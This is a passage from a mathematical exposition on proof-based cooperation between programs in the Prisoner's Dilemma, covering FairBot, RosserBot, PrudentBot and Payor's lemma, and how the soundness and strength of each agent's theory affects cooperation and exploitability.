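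EA also has a finite axiomatisation. Its induction principle has infinitely many instances, but a finite list of axioms implies them all. Let α be the conjunction of those axioms, and let T be any theory that proves α and whose proofs a program can check.

1. EA ⊢ □_T α, because this is a true Σ1 sentence.
2. One can turn any EA-proof of φ into a T-proof of φ by putting T's proof of α at the front and deriving the axioms from it.
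3. EA ⊢ □_EA φ → □_T φ, because EA can prove that the conversion in line 2 always works.

S must prove that both theories contain S. It must also prove the facts about the programs' code, and EA's exponential function matters for this. A FairBot that finds proof number n has first examined every text with a smaller number, so a number that codes the whole run is roughly exponential in n. EA proves that such a number exists, provided that the proof checker is reasonably fast. If a FairBot finds proof number n and then counts to a tower of n twos before it returns C, EA cannot prove that the count always ends, so the argument needs a stronger S.

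Two FairBots with ordinary code therefore cooperate whenever both their theories prove α. This argument uses known facts about EA, but there seems to be no published theorem that states the result for agents, and Barasz and colleagues leave S unspecified. The result agrees with Becker's observation that the logic CS is valid for any two theories containing EA, since cooperation also follows from CS.

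As an extreme case, let T₁ be EA plus the axiom that towers of twos of every height exist, and let T₂ be EA plus the negation of that axiom. Their FairBots cooperate even though the two theories share only the theorems of EA. If both theories prove φ, then EA can derive φ from the axiom and also from its negation, so EA proves φ without either.

### Different descriptions of the same axioms

A finite list of axioms also avoids trouble over how a program recognises axioms. Suppose a proof checker always accepts EA's axioms, but accepts PA's induction axiom number n only if none of the first n proofs in ZFC ends in a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, this checker accepts exactly the axioms of PA. But PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so it cannot rule out that the checker eventually starts rejecting induction axioms. PA therefore cannot prove that the checker's theory contains all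 of PA, and S = PA no longer works. S = EA still works, because EA only has to prove that the checker accepts a few particular axioms.

Solomon Feferman showed in 1960 that whether PA proves its own consistency can depend on how its axioms are described. Every axiom of PA satisfies the formula "x is an axiom of PA, and the axioms of PA up to x do not contradict each other". But if □_PA uses this formula to define the axioms, PA proves its own consistency, almost by construction. Kurahashi (2019), in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*, explains that Feferman's provability predicate satisfies D1 and D2 but not D3, because it is not Σ1.

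This description can't cause problems for FairBot, because no program can use it to test whether a sentence is an axiom. The test would require confirming that some axioms never lead to a contradiction, which would take an endless search. When a program has a working proof checker, "the checker accepts some proof of φ" is a Σ1 sentence. But an agent that reasons about an opponent must take the description of the axioms from the opponent's code, not from a textbook that lists the same axioms.

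### Only one agent needs Löb's theorem

Robinson's arithmetic, or Q, is roughly PA without induction. It proves every true Σ1 sentence but very few general facts. For example, it cannot prove that 0 + x = x for every x. The usual proofs of D2 and D3 require general facts about joining and transforming proofs, so they do not work in Q.

A FairBot that uses Q nevertheless cooperates with FairBot_PA. Let A be the sentence "FairBot_PA cooperates with FairBot_Q" and B the sentence "FairBot_Q cooperates with FairBot_PA".

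1. PA ⊢ □_PA B → A, from the code of FairBot_PA.
2. PA ⊢ A → □_Q A, because PA proves that Q proves every true Σ1 sentence.
3. PA ⊢ □_Q A → B, from the code of FairBot_Q.
4. PA ⊢ □_PA B → B, from lines 1 to 3.
5. PA ⊢ B, by Löb's theorem for PA.

FairBot_PA finds the proof of B and cooperates. A is then a true Σ1 sentence, so there is a proof of it in Q that verifies FairBot_PA's run, and FairBot_Q cooperates too. EA can replace PA in this argument, and any theory that contains Q can replace Q. Oesterheld's proof for a simulator and a FairBot has the same structure.

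The shared-subtheory theorem does not cover this match, since S would have to be a part of Q that satisfies the derivability conditions. So the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. One agent needs a theory in which Löb's theorem holds and which can prove the facts about both programs, while the other only needs to prove true statements about what programs output. If it can't do that, cooperation fails. For example, a FairBot whose theory has no axioms about numbers defects against everyone, including CooperateBot.

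### When both theories are weak

It is less clear what happens when two FairBots both use Q. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which follows from Löb's theorem, holds for Q, as A. Bezboruah and John Shepherdson proved. Pavel Pudlák later showed that no consistent theory that contains Q and has a computable list of axioms proves its own consistency. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (Pakhomov, 2019) explains that Pudlák's argument moves from the original theory to another theory, which the original can interpret and in which the derivability conditions hold. A similar argument probably shows that two FairBots using Q cooperate, but nobody seems to have published one.

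Georg Kreisel objected to results of this kind. He argued that if Q cannot prove the basic facts about proofs, it is doubtful that any formula expresses Q's consistency within Q. *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026) rejects this objection. The objection matters less for agents in any case, because FairBot_Q responds to whether a certain text exists, which does not depend on what a formula means within Q.

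Below Q, some theories prove their own consistency. Dan Willard constructed several, which *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) calls self-justifying. They include an axiom stating their own consistency and avoid Gödel's theorem by being weak in other ways. For example, those that prove their consistency for ordinary proofs do not prove that every number has a successor. Löb's theorem fails for any such theory W, because W proves Con(W), which is equivalent to □_W ⊥ → ⊥, but W is consistent and so does not prove ⊥.

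Pakhomov considers Willard's theories not completely natural, because constructing some of their axioms requires the diagonal lemma. He gives a more natural example, a set theory called H_<ω (H for short). For each n, H has an axiom stating that the number n exists, but it doesn't prove that every number has a successor. A proof in H can use only finitely many of these axioms, and some finite collection of sets satisfies all the axioms it uses, so the proof cannot end in a contradiction. Pakhomov shows that H itself can prove a version of this.

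His paper does not discuss agents, but we can use the finite collections to work out what happens when two FairBots both use H. Suppose H proves that FairBot₂ cooperates, and let n be the largest number whose existence the proof takes as an axiom. The proof's conclusion must be true in a collection that contains only the numbers up to n. So some number no larger than n codes a run in which FairBot₂ returns C. That run includes an H-proof that FairBot₁ cooperates, and this second proof's number is smaller than n. The first proof's number is larger than n, because the axiom stating that n exists takes more than n symbols to write.

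Every proof that one of them cooperates therefore requires a proof with a smaller number that the other does. The numbers can't keep decreasing forever, so no such proofs exist, and both FairBots defect even though their theories are sound and share every axiom. The theories lack a way to prove that a program halts without naming a number as large as its running time. Löb's theorem provides one in stronger theories.

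A FairBot that uses H does cooperate with FairBot_PA, by the five-line proof with H in place of Q. This FairBot is in effect a CopyBot, which can follow an opponent's run to the end but gets stuck against another program that does the same.

### Stopping at the first answer

FairBot searches only for a proof that its opponent cooperates. A variant called RosserBot, after the logician J. Barkley Rosser, also searches for a proof that its opponent defects, and stops at whichever proof it finds first. The notation □ᴿφ stands for the sentence "there is a proof of φ, and no proof of ¬φ comes before it". RosserBot cooperates if □ᴿφ holds when φ is the sentence "my opponent cooperates".

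If T is consistent, it never proves both φ and ¬φ, so □ᴿφ is true exactly when □φ is, as *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) points out. But T cannot prove that it is consistent, so it cannot prove in general that the two are equivalent. This is enough to make Löb's theorem fail for □ᴿ. Whenever T refutes φ, it can prove ¬□ᴿφ by checking that no proof of φ comes before the refutation, and so it proves □ᴿφ → φ.

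Now let RosserBot play a copy of itself, and let φ be the sentence that it cooperates. From the code, T ⊢ φ ↔ □ᴿφ. Every sentence that T proves or refutes satisfies this equivalence, so it allows both copies to find a proof of cooperation or both to find a proof of defection. There may be a third possibility, in which T neither proves nor refutes φ and both searches run forever. Kurahashi (2014), in *Rosser-type Henkin sentences and local reflection principles*, shows that for some orderings of proofs there are undecided sentences that satisfy the equivalence, and for others T proves or refutes every sentence that satisfies it.

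The outcome can therefore depend on details of the search that have no effect on two FairBots. The usual argument fails at the step from □φ to φ. A proof that the other copy cooperates leads RosserBot to cooperate only if no proof of defection comes first, and T cannot rule out an earlier proof of defection without proving its own consistency.

RosserBot does better against FairBot. Let both use PA, and let A now be the sentence "RosserBot cooperates with FairBot" and B the sentence "FairBot cooperates with RosserBot".

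1. PA ⊢ □¬B → □⊥. FairBot defects only if PA does not prove A, which implies that PA is consistent. So a proof of ¬B would give a proof of Con(PA), and PA can prove that this would make it inconsistent.
2. PA ⊢ □B → (A ∨ □⊥). If there is a proof of B, RosserBot cooperates unless a proof of ¬B comes first, in which case line 1 applies.
3. PA ⊢ A → B, because A is a Σ1 sentence. If it is true, PA proves it, and FairBot cooperates.
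4. PA ⊢ □⊥ → B, because an inconsistent PA would prove A.
5. PA ⊢ □B → B, from lines 2 to 4.
6. PA ⊢ B, by Löb's theorem.

PA is consistent, so RosserBot finds no proof of ¬B. It finds the proof of B and cooperates, and FairBot does the same. Lines 5 and 6 use FairBot's ordinary box, for which Löb's theorem holds. As in the match between PA and Q, one agent of the right kind is enough.

### What Payor's lemma saves

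Payor's lemma states that if T proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then T proves φ. For PA this adds nothing to Löb's theorem. *Comparing Payor and Loeb* notes that □(□φ → φ) is equivalent to □φ in PA, so the two results have equivalent hypotheses. The lemma becomes useful when □ lacks some of the properties of provability in PA.

The proof doesn't use D3, so the lemma holds in every normal modal logic, as *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out. Normal modal logics are a large family that includes GL. The proof also works if we replace D2 with a weaker rule: if T ⊢ φ → ψ, then T ⊢ □φ → □ψ.

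So the lemma can hold for Rosser's kind of search, where Löb's theorem always fails. According to Kurahashi, no Rosser predicate satisfies both D2 and D3, but some satisfy D2. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) mentions another that satisfies D3 together with the weaker rule. Suppose □ᴿ is either kind of predicate, and each member of a group cooperates if and only if □ᴿ(□ᴿE → E), where E is the statement that everyone cooperates. By the lemma, T proves E, and they all cooperate. But these predicates depend on specially constructed orders of proofs. Other Rosser predicates satisfy neither D2 nor D3, so a programmer can't assume that an arbitrary search order will work.

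James Payor's post *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* describes several agents that use the same idea. In the simplest pair, the first agent tries to prove "if I cooperate, so does my opponent", and the second tries to prove that the first cooperates. To find its proof, the first agent has to show that its own cooperation would be provable. Payor considers this a flaw, because an agent might cooperate for reasons its opponent cannot verify. He therefore has the first agent try to prove "if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates", which is his version of FairBot's rule, □(□A → B). The first agent can then read □A → B directly from the second agent's code.

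For larger groups, he gives two options. Each member can ask what the others would do if its own cooperation were provable, and the proof then removes one member at a time. Or the group can agree on a shared process X, which activates if it can prove that its provable activation would make everyone cooperate. The second option has a simpler proof, but everyone has to trust X.

### Payor's agents with separate theories

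If the agents use different theories, the rule □(□A → B) has two boxes to fill in. Let the first agent search for proofs in T₁, and let its opponent be FairBot₂, which cooperates if and only if T₂ proves A. The natural choice for the inner box is the opponent's:

A ↔ □₁(□₂A → B).

T₁ proves □₂A → B from FairBot₂'s code, so the first agent cooperates. A is then a true Σ1 sentence, so T₂ proves it and FairBot₂ cooperates. The argument needs neither Löb's theorem nor Payor's lemma. It requires only that T₁ prove this one fact about FairBot₂'s code and that T₂ prove true Σ1 sentences.

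If the programmer writes □₁ for the inner box instead, the code no longer gives the implication directly. T₁ would have to derive "T₂ proves A" from "T₁ proves A", and T₂ may be the weaker theory. The two agents still cooperate if both theories contain EA, but the proof uses Löb's theorem for the joint box.

Using the opponent's box creates a new risk, because the first agent has to find out which theory the opponent uses. Suppose a defector is labeled with a theory that has no theorems. T₁ can prove that this theory does not prove A, so □₂A → B is trivially true, and the first agent cooperates with the defector. To be safe, the agent should accept only theories that contain Q or otherwise prove every true Σ1 sentence. With this restriction, the agent is unexploitable if T₁ is Σ1-sound. When it cooperates, A is true, so T₂ proves A, and T₁ can prove this and therefore B.

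The group rule in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* requires each member's theory to prove □_E E → E. It carries the same risk, since □_E refers to every member's theory. The post rules this out by assuming that all the theories extend PA. But with □_E, Payor's lemma does not need the mixed principles of CS. If each member used only its own box inside the rule, the lemma would not apply directly, because the members' conditions would not combine into the lemma's hypothesis for any single box.

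Payor doubts how far his constructions get away from Löb's theorem, and he shows that one of them yields a proof of it. Assume T ⊢ □φ → φ, and take a process X with X ↔ □(X → φ). If X activates, T proves X → φ. By D3, T also proves that X activates, so it proves φ, and φ holds by the assumption. This shows that T ⊢ X → φ, so X does activate, and φ follows. Unlike the proof of Payor's lemma, this derivation uses D3 and a self-referential X. In a later note, Payor writes that he thinks the constructions are better founded than the Löb-based approach but cannot yet explain why.

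*Comparing Payor and Loeb* makes a more practical case for the lemma, arguing that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile and that a difference as small as PA against PA+1 "can make or break cooperation". That isn't true of two FairBots, which cooperate despite this difference and much larger ones. The post is mainly about agents that assign probabilities to sentences, and about a more general procedure that searches for the best outcome an agent can bring about by acting on a proof. An agent can be confident that its beliefs about φ are accurate while considering φ itself unlikely, so Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilities in any simple way. The post suggests that Payor's lemma may be easier to adapt, but it does not yet have a decision procedure based on the lemma.

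## Which assumptions about soundness and consistency each agent needs

Two FairBots can cooperate even if one of them uses a theory with a false axiom, but that FairBot may still be exploitable. Cooperation and unexploitability rest on different assumptions. Barasz and colleagues prove that FairBot cooperates with itself without assuming that Peano Arithmetic is sound or even consistent, but they call it unexploitable only "presuming that Peano Arithmetic is sound".

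A FairBot cooperates because a certain proof exists, whether or not the axioms behind the proof are true. To show that a FairBot defects, one has to show that no such proof exists. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, results about defection must at least assume that a theory is consistent. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* makes no such assumption to show that FairBot_PA and an ε-grounded FairBot cooperate, but it assumes that PA+1 is consistent to show that PrudentBot defects when it demands too high a probability θ.

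### How much soundness safety requires

FairBot_T is unexploitable if T is Σ1-sound, even if T is wrong about more complex sentences. Levine similarly assumes only that PA proves no falsehoods about what the programs output. The argument requires the statement that an agent cooperates to be a Σ1 sentence. Duclaux and colleagues' definition meets this requirement, since "π plays C against π′" means that π, run on the code of π′, halts with output C.

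The agents in Barasz and colleagues' framework are formulas, which can express rules that no program could carry out. The blog post *Yet More Modal Combat* describes one such agent, which a commenter calls EsotericBot. It uses a weak theory W and a strong theory S. If W proves that the opponent cooperates, EsotericBot defects, because it assumes it can exploit such an opponent. Otherwise, it cooperates if S proves that the opponent cooperates. EsotericBot therefore cooperates exactly when the search for a proof in S succeeds and the search in W fails, so "EsotericBot cooperates" is not a Σ1 sentence. The post assumes that the theories never prove anything false, and a commenter suggests that soundness for a class of sentences called Δ2 would be enough.

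Σ1-soundness is still enough, because a Σ1-sound theory T that contains Q proves no false sentence built from Σ1 sentences with "and", "or" and "not".

1. Rewrite the sentence as a list of clauses joined by "and", where each clause joins Σ1 sentences and negations of Σ1 sentences with "or". T proves every clause, and at least one of them is false.
2. In the false clause, every unnegated Σ1 sentence is false and every negated one is true.
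3. T proves the true ones, so it can strike their negations from the clause.
4. What remains is a disjunction of false Σ1 sentences. This is itself a false Σ1 sentence, which T cannot prove. (If nothing remains, T is inconsistent.)

The same argument covers every modal agent, since its move depends only on which proofs exist. But a Σ1-sound theory can still prove a false statement about an agent whose move is defined by a more complex formula. For example, suppose an agent cooperates if and only if PA is not Σ1-sound. The theory PA + "PA is not Σ1-sound" is Σ1-sound despite its false axiom, and it proves that this agent cooperates. The agent actually defects, because PA is Σ1-sound. However, no program can follow this agent's rule.

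### Exploiting a FairBot that uses PA + ¬Con(PA)

Let U again be PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent but not Σ1-sound. The following program exploits FairBot_U:

```
SearchBot(opponent):
    for n = 0, 1, 2, ...:
        if n is the number of a PA-proof of 0 = 1:
            return C
```

1. U ⊢ □_PA ⊥, because this is U's extra axiom.
2. U ⊢ □_PA ⊥ → [SearchBot(FairBot_U) = C], from SearchBot's code.
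3. U ⊢ [SearchBot(FairBot_U) = C].

FairBot_U finds the proof that SearchBot cooperates, so it cooperates. PA is consistent, so SearchBot never finds a proof of a contradiction in PA and never returns C. In Barasz and colleagues' framework, an agent that does not cooperate defects, so SearchBot gets 3 points and FairBot_U gets 0. FairBot_PA is safe against SearchBot, because PA would have to prove its own inconsistency to prove that SearchBot cooperates.

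Even an opponent that was not designed around contradictions can exploit FairBot_U. Barasz and colleagues mention TrollBot, an agent that cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. U proves that PA is inconsistent and therefore proves everything, so U also proves that TrollBot cooperates with everyone. FairBot_U then cooperates with TrollBot. But FairBot_U defects against DefectBot, because U is consistent and proves that DefectBot defects. PA does not prove that FairBot_U cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against FairBot_U.

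Any other theory T that contains EA and proves a false Σ1 sentence has the same weakness. The false sentence states that some computation halts with a given result, so an opponent can run that computation and return C if it gets that result. T proves that this opponent cooperates, but the opponent never does. So for theories that contain EA, FairBot_T is unexploitable exactly when T is Σ1-sound.

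### Opponents that actually return D

SearchBot never returns a move, so it does not count as a defector if defecting requires halting and returning D. Under that definition, FairBot_U is safe as long as T is consistent. If T proves that a program returns C, T also proves that it does not return D. That second statement is a Π1 sentence, meaning the negation of a Σ1 sentence. *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (2020) points out that an extension of Q is consistent if and only if it proves no false Π1 sentence. So if T is consistent and proves that the opponent returns C, the opponent does not return D.

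Duclaux and colleagues allow only programs that halt against each other. They assume their proof system is sound, but consistency would be enough to make a FairBot safe in their setting.

A tournament might instead set a time limit and treat a program that exceeds it as a defector. A FairBot should then search for a proof that its opponent returns C *within the limit*. U is correct about finite calculations, including whether SearchBot returns C in time, so FairBot_U would defect. SearchBot's trick works only if the rules count running too long as defection and the sentence FairBot tries to prove doesn't mention the limit.

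If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, so FairBot_T cooperates with every opponent, like CooperateBot. Gottlob Frege published axioms in 1893 meant as a foundation for arithmetic, and Bertrand Russell later found a contradiction in them. A FairBot that used those axioms would cooperate with DefectBot once its search reached a proof based on Russell's argument. The table gives FairBot_T's move for theories that contain EA, counting an endless search as defection.

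| Theory T | Against its copy | Against an opponent that returns D | Against an opponent that never returns a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1-sound, such as PA | C | D | D |
| Consistent but not Σ1-sound, such as PA + ¬Con(PA) | C | D | C against some, such as SearchBot |
| Inconsistent | C | C | C |

### Each agent relies on its own theory

When FairBot_PA+1 plays FairBot_U, PA+1 can prove that U proves some sentence A. It can then conclude that FairBot_U, which searches for a U-proof of A, will cooperate. It does not conclude that A is true, and U's false axiom is never used in a proof in PA+1. FairBot_PA+1 is therefore as safe against FairBot_U as against any other opponent. Even an opponent with an inconsistent theory poses no danger to it, and the whole risk falls on the programmer who chose the unsound theory.

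FairBot_U and FairBot_PA+1 cooperate and get 2 points each. The player who submitted FairBot_U cannot do better, because FairBot_PA+1 is unexploitable. But if never returning a move counts as defecting, the other player could get 3 by switching to SearchBot, so the pair is not a program equilibrium. A shared subtheory is enough for two FairBots to cooperate, but an equilibrium also requires that neither player can exploit the other's program. Σ1-soundness of both theories guarantees this, even if the theories contradict each other on more complex statements.

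### What a stronger theory adds

Every theory that contains Q proves all true Σ1 sentences, and a Σ1-sound theory proves no false ones. So all Σ1-sound theories that contain Q prove the same Σ1 sentences, namely the true ones. For example, if ZFC is Σ1-sound, then PA and ZFC prove that the same programs halt with output C, even though ZFC is much stronger.

The fact holds even for theories weaker than Q. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) uses a theory called R₀, whose axioms are little more than addition and multiplication tables for particular numbers. For any set of numbers that a program can list, the paper gives a formula that a Σ1-sound theory containing R₀ proves for exactly the numbers in the set. The codes of programs that cooperate with a given FairBot form such a set.

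With unlimited search, a FairBot whose theory is Σ1-sound and contains Q makes the same move as any opponent that is a program. If the opponent returns C, the theory proves this and FairBot cooperates. Otherwise there is no proof, and FairBot defects. Replacing PA with ZFC therefore does not help FairBot recognise more cooperative programs. When two FairBots meet, the choice of theory can still affect whether they both cooperate or both defect. Two FairBots that use Pakhomov's theory H both defect, but any two whose theories contain EA cooperate.

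If W contains Q and the proof searches are unlimited, EsotericBot and FairBot_T cannot both cooperate, however strong T is. If they did, FairBot_T's cooperation would be a true Σ1 sentence, so W would prove it and EsotericBot would defect. A commenter on *Yet More Modal Combat* argues that EsotericBot can cooperate with FairBot_T only if T proves that W is consistent. That suggests using a strong T, but here even a T that proves W consistent is not enough for mutual cooperation.

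The strength of a theory matters when cooperation depends on a proof search failing. Two EsotericBots with W = PA and S = ZFC cooperate with each other because ZFC can prove that PA is consistent, and therefore that both searches in PA fail. If S were also PA, EsotericBot would never cooperate with anyone, since any proof it found in S would also be a proof in W. FairBot_ZFC, unlike FairBot_PA, cooperates with the agent that cooperates if and only if PA is consistent, again because ZFC can prove PA's consistency.

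A stronger theory also carries more risk. ZFC proves every theorem of PA, so if ZFC is Σ1-sound, so is PA, but PA could be Σ1-sound even if ZFC were not. ZFC adds this risk without enabling any new cooperation for a programmer who expects to meet only programs and has unlimited time to search for proofs.

### Why no agent can prove its own theory sound

FairBot_T can prove that it is safe against an opponent X only if it can prove that X cooperates. Let q be the sentence "X cooperates with FairBot_T". FairBot_T is safe against X if its own cooperation implies q, which is the sentence □_T q → q. By Löb's theorem, T proves this sentence only if it proves q. FairBot_T cannot even prove that it is safe against DefectBot, because this would amount to proving that T is consistent.

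*Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σ_n-definable theories* (Chao and Seraji, 2016) proves a general version: no Σ1-sound theory with a computable list of axioms proves its own Σ1-soundness. This holds for extensions of PA, and also for theories too weak to contain Q, as long as their language has a symbol for exponentiation. The paper also constructs a consistent extension of PA that proves its own consistency, but a FairBot could not use it because no program can determine which sentences are its axioms.

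These results limit what an agent can prove in its own theory, but they give no reason to doubt the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people may have a conclusive argument that a theory is consistent even though the theory does not prove it. A programmer who accepts that PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers can submit FairBot_PA on that basis, but an agent that acts only on PA-proofs cannot approve it that way. This matters if the agent has to choose a program to play on its behalf.

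### Trusting a weaker theory

An agent that wants to prove that its FairBot is unexploitable could choose one that uses a weaker theory than the agent's own. PA proves that EA is Σ1-sound, so an agent that reasons in PA can prove that FairBot_EA is unexploitable. Likewise, ZFC proves that PA is Σ1-sound, so an agent that reasons in ZFC can prove that FairBot_PA is unexploitable.

With unlimited search, using the weaker theory EA does not reduce cooperation with programs. FairBot_EA cooperates with its copy, with FairBot_PA and with FairBot_ZFC, and can prove the same Σ1 facts as they can. It loses cooperation only with opponents that cooperate on the condition that some search fails, when EA cannot prove that the search will fail.

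One might expect PA+1 to be strong enough to approve FairBot_PA, since it has Con(PA) as an axiom. It can prove that FairBot_PA is safe against every opponent that halts and returns D, because consistency is enough for this. But it cannot prove that PA is Σ1-sound:

1. Suppose PA+1 proves that PA is Σ1-sound.
2. If PA+1 were inconsistent, PA would prove ¬Con(PA), which is a Σ1 sentence.
3. By Σ1-soundness, ¬Con(PA) would be true, which contradicts PA+1's axiom.
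4. PA+1 can carry out this argument, so it proves its own consistency, which is impossible.

The same reasoning applies to every PA+n, so adding more consistency axioms never yields the assumption that makes FairBot_PA safe against SearchBot and similar opponents.

A proof that a weaker theory is sound is also only as reliable as the theory used to prove it, since an unsound theory could prove that U is Σ1-sound even if it isn't. If each agent in a series chose the next one's program in this way, each would have to use a weaker theory than the last, and cooperation is no longer guaranteed for theories weaker than EA.

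### Requiring several theories to agree

A programmer who is unsure which theory to trust could use several, for example by having the agent cooperate only if T₁ and T₂ both prove that its opponent cooperates. The agent is then unexploitable if at least one of the theories is Σ1-sound, and the programmer does not have to know which. With U and PA+1, the agent is FairBot_PA, because the theorems the two theories share are exactly those of PA. This agent defects against SearchBot because PA+1 does not prove that SearchBot cooperates.

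Agreement between two unsound theories gives no protection, even if their errors differ. Suppose T₁ wrongly proves that computation M₁ halts, and T₂ wrongly proves that M₂ halts. An opponent can run M₁ and M₂ in parallel and cooperate as soon as either halts. If the theories contain EA, both prove that this opponent cooperates, although it never does.

Two agents that require agreement among their theories still cooperate if all those theories contain EA, because EA proves that they cooperate and every theory containing EA therefore proves it too. However, including a theory with no axioms about numbers would make an agent reject every opponent.

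A less strict agent could consult n theories and cooperate if at least k of them prove that its opponent will. If fewer than k are unsound for Σ1 sentences, any k that prove this include a sound one, so the agent is unexploitable. If k of them are unsound and contain EA, an opponent can run k computations side by side and exploit it. Having k theories that contain EA is enough for cooperation. With three theories and k = 2, the agent can tolerate one theory that proves falsehoods and another that is too weak to prove anything useful. Raising k to 3 protects it against two unsound theories, but then a single weak one can prevent it from ever cooperating.

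## Agents that must prove that an opponent would defect

Two FairBots cooperate whenever both their theories contain EA, however much the theories differ otherwise. But when an agent must also prove that its opponent would *defect* against somebody else, even a small difference between the theories can prevent cooperation. For an agent called PrudentBot, the difference between PA and PA+1 can be enough.

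### Why defect against an unconditional cooperator?

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2 points, although it would get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious flaw and think people overlook it because they picture CooperateBot as a person. In their example, you have a cold and must decide whether to go out. The virus could mutate and make you so ill that you end up in hospital, where it has a small chance of starting an outbreak. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a CooperateBot, yet you would not infect your friends in return for the virus not mutating. Patrick LaVictoire, a co-author, wrote when announcing the paper in 2013 that an agent should not make concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on it. He added that if you care about the cooperator's welfare, the payoffs are different and the game may not be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

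A reader of the announcement found a series of opponents against which this policy scores poorly. PsTitTatBot[0] is CooperateBot, and each later PsTitTatBot[N] runs its opponent against PsTitTatBot[N−1] and copies the opponent's move. FairBot cooperates with all of them and gets 2 points each time. An agent that defects against CooperateBot gets 3 points from PsTitTatBot[0], but PsTitTatBot[1] then defects against it. If the agent defects in return, PsTitTatBot[2] defects too, and so on, so the agent gets only 1 point against each bot after the first. LaVictoire accepted these lower scores because he expected CooperateBots to be more common than such programs.

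An agent cannot distinguish CooperateBot from FairBot if it considers only what can be proved about the opponent's move against it. Barasz and colleagues prove this for modal agents of rank 0, which are limited in this way. Suppose such an agent X and FairBot_PA cooperate with each other. Then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot_PA, and therefore that FairBot_PA cooperates with X. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X, so X's formula gives the same result for both opponents, and X cooperates with CooperateBot too.

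### PrudentBot

PrudentBot solves this problem by asking how its opponent treats DefectBot:

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent cooperates with PrudentBot"
       and PA+1 proves "opponent defects against DefectBot":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

This section calls the two conditions the *cooperation test* and the *DefectBot test*. CooperateBot passes only the cooperation test, and DefectBot passes only the DefectBot test. LaVictoire recalls that an earlier agent, Masquerade, did almost everything the group wanted but did not cooperate with the original FairBot. The group found PrudentBot only after two members wrote a program to compute the outcomes of matches.

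**Theorem.** PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with its copy and with FairBot_PA, and defects against CooperateBot.

PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot_PA. It defects against CooperateBot because PA+1 is consistent and so does not prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot.

For the match with FairBot_PA, let A be the sentence "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot_PA" and B the sentence "FairBot_PA cooperates with PrudentBot".

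1. PA ⊢ [FairBot_PA(DefectBot) = C] → □_PA ⊥. FairBot_PA would need a PA-proof that DefectBot cooperates, but PA proves that it defects.
2. PA+1 ⊢ [FairBot_PA(DefectBot) = D], from line 1 and the axiom Con(PA).
3. PA ⊢ □_PA+1 [FairBot_PA(DefectBot) = D], because PA can check the proof in line 2.
4. PA ⊢ □_PA B → A, because by line 3 only the cooperation test remains.
5. PA ⊢ □_PA A → B, from FairBot_PA's code.
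6. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem, as for two FairBots.

PA only has to prove that a certain proof in PA+1 exists, which does not require proving Con(PA). The match between two PrudentBots works the same way, because PrudentBot also cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* gives a similar proof for PrudentBot and CIMCIC, the agent that looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.

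### Why PA is not enough for both tests

PA cannot prove that FairBot_PA defects against DefectBot, because PA would then prove its own consistency. Barasz and colleagues note that a PrudentBot using PA for both tests would no longer cooperate with itself.

This variant would not cooperate with any modal agent. Suppose PA proves that a modal agent X defects against DefectBot and cooperates with the variant. The theory U = PA + ¬Con(PA) contains PA, so it proves both statements. U also proves every sentence of the form □_PA φ, and X's move depends only on such sentences, so U proves that X makes the same move against every opponent. U would then be inconsistent. But U is consistent, so no such X exists.

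The variant still cooperates with CopyBot, a non-modal agent that runs its opponent and copies its move. PA can prove that CopyBot defects against DefectBot by following the run. The proof needs no consistency assumption because CopyBot's defection doesn't depend on a proof search failing. For the same reason, an author's choice of theory never causes a simulator to fail the DefectBot test.

### PrudentBot against a FairBot that uses ZFC

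Barasz and colleagues define PrudentBot for PA and the theories PA+n above it. These definitions determine the outcome when PrudentBot meets an agent that uses ZFC.

FairBot_ZFC cooperates with DefectBot if and only if ZFC proves that DefectBot cooperates. ZFC proves that DefectBot defects, so this happens only if ZFC is inconsistent. Therefore

[FairBot_ZFC(DefectBot) = D] ↔ Con(ZFC).

FairBot_ZFC passes the DefectBot test only if PA+1 proves Con(ZFC). ZFC proves everything PA+1 proves, so ZFC would then prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. PrudentBot therefore defects. If ZFC is Σ1-sound, it does not prove the false statement that PrudentBot cooperates, so FairBot_ZFC defects too. They get 1 point each, although both cooperate with FairBot_PA.

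FairBot_PA+1 fails the test in the same way, because PA+1 cannot prove Con(PA+1). *Comparing Payor and Loeb* claims that the difference between PA and PA+1 can determine whether agents cooperate. This is true for a FairBot and a PrudentBot, but not for two FairBots.

PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot_U even though U contains the false axiom ¬Con(PA). FairBot_U defects against DefectBot if and only if U is consistent, and PA+1 can prove that it is, because U is consistent if PA is. The DefectBot test requires only that PA+1 can prove the opponent's axioms consistent, not that they are true. So PrudentBot cooperates with a FairBot whose theory contradicts PA+1, but not with one that uses PA+1 itself.

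Disagreement over the continuum hypothesis (CH) is harmless for a similar reason. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC + CH and ZFC + ¬CH are both consistent if ZFC is, and PA can prove both results. A PrudentBot whose DefectBot test uses a theory that proves Con(ZFC) therefore accepts a FairBot that uses either ZFC + CH or ZFC + ¬CH.

### Two PrudentBots with different theories

PrudentBot[T, V] denotes the agent that uses T for the cooperation test and V for the DefectBot test. The original is PrudentBot[PA, PA+1]. We assume that every theory used contains EA and is Σ1-sound.

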